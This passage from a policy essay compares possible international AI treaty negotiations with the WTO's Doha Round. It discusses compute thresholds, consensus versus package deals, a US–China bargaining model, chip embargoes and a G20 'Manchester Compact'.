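Negotiators of an AI agreement would have plenty of numbers to argue over. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first threshold at anything from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. By comparison, ministers in Geneva broke off talks over whether to set a safeguard trigger at 110% or 140%. The EU uses 10^25 to identify models with systemic risk, which it regulates more closely but does not ban. Even if the cautious side won a lower threshold, the limit could be loose by the time it was agreed. If the threefold annual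 trend held, a limit of 10^21 that took a little over eight years to negotiate would permit roughly what 10^25 permits now.

Governments would also have to keep changing the threshold after they had agreed on it. Under one proposal, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to do this, and other researchers want a revision every couple of months. If every revision needed the consent of all members, any member could hold out each time. Consensus protects the status quo. In the WTO, this means that existing market access survives a failed round. In an AI treaty, an unrevised threshold would allow increasingly dangerous models every year, so a member that wanted looser limits could get them by objecting to any change. This is a good reason to leave revisions to a small council or a technical body, even if the treaty itself needs wide support.

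In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked whether one international organisation should deal with AI or many bodies should share the work. They thought a central body would have more political weight and would spare governments from following many forums, but that it could be slow and brittle and have difficulty combining strict rules with wide membership. Some of their evidence on slowness came from trade talks. Governments finished the first GATT tariff talks in eight months in 1947 but needed 91 months for the Uruguay Round.

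They concluded that a well-designed central body could do good if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation. They were asking about institutions, which is a little different from asking about bundling. The WTO is a central body that has also concluded separate agreements, and two governments can insist on a package without any institution. But coherence is a useful test for packages too. By that test, training limits could be bundled with inspections but not with farm tariffs.

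Several later proposals fall in between. *Global AI Governance* (Roberts et al., 2024) argues for strengthening the existing loose set of institutions, because rivalry between states and disputes over priorities make an ambitious new institution unrealistic. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. States could then accept the general duties before settling the details, but, as with the WTO's 2004 framework, they would still have the hardest decisions to make.

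### How the bargaining would differ from July 2008

Five features of the Doha talks strongly influenced their outcome. The table compares the talks on these features with two kinds of AI package, one between the United States and China and one that every state would have to accept.

| | Doha, July 2008 | US–China package | Package needing every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indispensable governments | Most of the seven | Two | The same two, but all have a veto |
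| If talks fail | WTO rights continue | Development continues without joint limits | The same |
| States outside the deal | Benefit from MFN tariff cuts | May catch up and undo the limits | None, if it succeeds |
| Links between the parts | Mostly payment for concessions | Partly technical | Partly technical, plus each state's demands |
| Going ahead without a hold-out | Not credible | Credible only against third countries | Excluded by the rule |

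The strongest reason to expect an all-or-nothing AI agreement to do better is that few governments are indispensable to it. If two parties each have an independent 99% chance of accepting, both accept 98% of the time, compared with 21% for all of the WTO's 153 members. But the Doha talks also failed when only four governments were in the room, and even two can deadlock if they want incompatible things.

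Whether Washington and Beijing do depends largely on how they see the alternative. A WTO member that rejected the Doha package could expect its trade to go on much as before. Scher and colleagues think the alternative to an AI agreement is a race with something like a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure that they say many experts find plausible. Suppose a government values its lead in AI at 5 and a catastrophe at −100, and a treaty would remove both. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, racing on is worth

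5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5

and the treaty is better. If it puts the chance at 1%, racing is worth +4, and it will sign only if the treaty also brings a concession worth more than 4.

American officials have lately spoken more like the second government. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Evenett's account of the Doha Round, in which exporters saw too little gain to fight for the deal, also applies here. A better negotiating rule would not help much if one of the two essential governments prefers no deal. New evidence of danger might change that preference, and it could arrive within months, whereas nothing comparable was likely to change India's view of its rice farmers.

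Countries that stay out are a more serious problem for an AI agreement than for a trade agreement. Exporters in a country outside a tariff agreement may take some of the new sales, but the tariffs still fall, whereas a country outside a training limit might build the system that the limit was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US–China pause without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. An AI agreement based on critical mass, the Warwick Commission's remedy for the WTO, would therefore have to include nearly every country able to build such systems.

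However, the participants could withhold chips from outsiders, whereas the MFN rule mostly prevents WTO members from withholding benefits in this way. Researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A few firms make the advanced chips, so a government that refused to limit training could lose its supply. This resembles Conconi and Perroni's link between trade and pollution, which helped when trade was important enough. By the same reasoning, a chip embargo would deter a country that must import chips but do little against one that makes its own.

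Under the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, an uncertified country would lose access to both chips and customers, which comes close to the threat that closed the Uruguay Round. But a WTO member whose goods were turned away could complain that the importer had broken the MFN rule, and the importer would have to justify the ban under one of the WTO's exceptions.

The threat also requires the backing of both leading powers. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to set rules and standards. Such a coalition could agree sooner than the whole world and be useful for common testing standards. But it could not limit Chinese training runs, and its members might refuse to limit their own while China stayed outside.

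### Two governments or all of them

Suppose there are two leading AI powers, A and B. A is ahead and controls the supply of advanced chips, while B wants the chips and wants to catch up. They are considering two measures, with the annual gains and losses shown below.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits with inspections | +3 | −1 |
| Chip sales to B, for monitored use | −1 | +3 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |

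B refuses to accept inspections alone, and A refuses to supply chips alone. Both accept the two measures together, so the package rule helps. It also lets each side punish cheating, since A can stop the chips if B expels the inspectors, and B can expel the inspectors if A stops the chips. A and B could still treat the measures as one bargain while carrying them out in stages, starting with a first shipment in exchange for a first inspection.

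Now suppose that A and B put the same package to all 193 members of the United Nations and require everyone's consent. If each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting, as in the WTO example, the chance that all would accept would be only about 14%. Voting in blocs would improve the odds, but any state could still refuse to sign unless it received a share of the 4 a year that A and B together gain from the package. Some states would make reasonable requests, such as for help with testing or access to medical uses of AI. Others could ask for a concession on an unrelated dispute. A and B cannot easily tell which requests are justified, and every concession to one state encourages others to make demands.

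A and B would do better to start without the others and then try to bring them in. Suppose a third country, C, is two years behind and stays out. A and B then gain 4 a year for two years, a total of 8, before C's progress makes the limits pointless. If they instead spend seven years seeking universal consent, they gain nothing in that time, and C may have caught up anyway. The two years are useful mainly as time to bring C in, by offering it chips only if it joins. C's refusal matters a great deal, but it cannot prevent the first agreement from taking effect.

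If A and B agree first, their agreement would probably serve their own interests first, a problem the West African cotton countries would recognise. They might preserve their lead by keeping advanced chips from countries that pose no danger, and justify this as a safety measure. Wide consultation before the two governments fix their terms would reduce the risk. So would a right for later members to join on the same conditions, which the Warwick Commission asked for in trade. Neither measure requires giving every country a veto.

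The example's main assumption is that A and B both gain. If A values its lead so highly that the first measure is worth 0 instead of +3, its total falls to −1 and the package fails even without the other 191 governments' vetoes. A universal AI package would probably stall much as Doha did, with some objections serious and others tactical. A two-power package is better structured, but it can pass only if both powers see enough danger to accept it, and at least one does not yet seem to.

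The Manchester Compact lies between these cases. The G20 has far fewer members than the UN, but it includes the two governments that matter most. In September, months before Burnham's announcement, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The guardrail on independent checks is most open to this objection, although existing institutes could do the checking.

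Britain seems to be starting modestly. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, describes Britain's first task as winning consensus on technical standards for advanced AI, with the four guardrails as a base. G20 leaders have proceeded without a major member before, adopting a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 despite an American boycott. They can adopt a statement of principles that way, but the other members would need Washington's help to inspect anything under rules on American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

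If Britain lets members adopt the guardrails one at a time, they could begin exchanging incident reports while they argue over the checks. The Americans might then feel less pressure to accept the checks, though incident reports are a small incentive for a government that opposes oversight in principle. If Britain insists on all four together, an objection to the checks will also hold up the incident reports.
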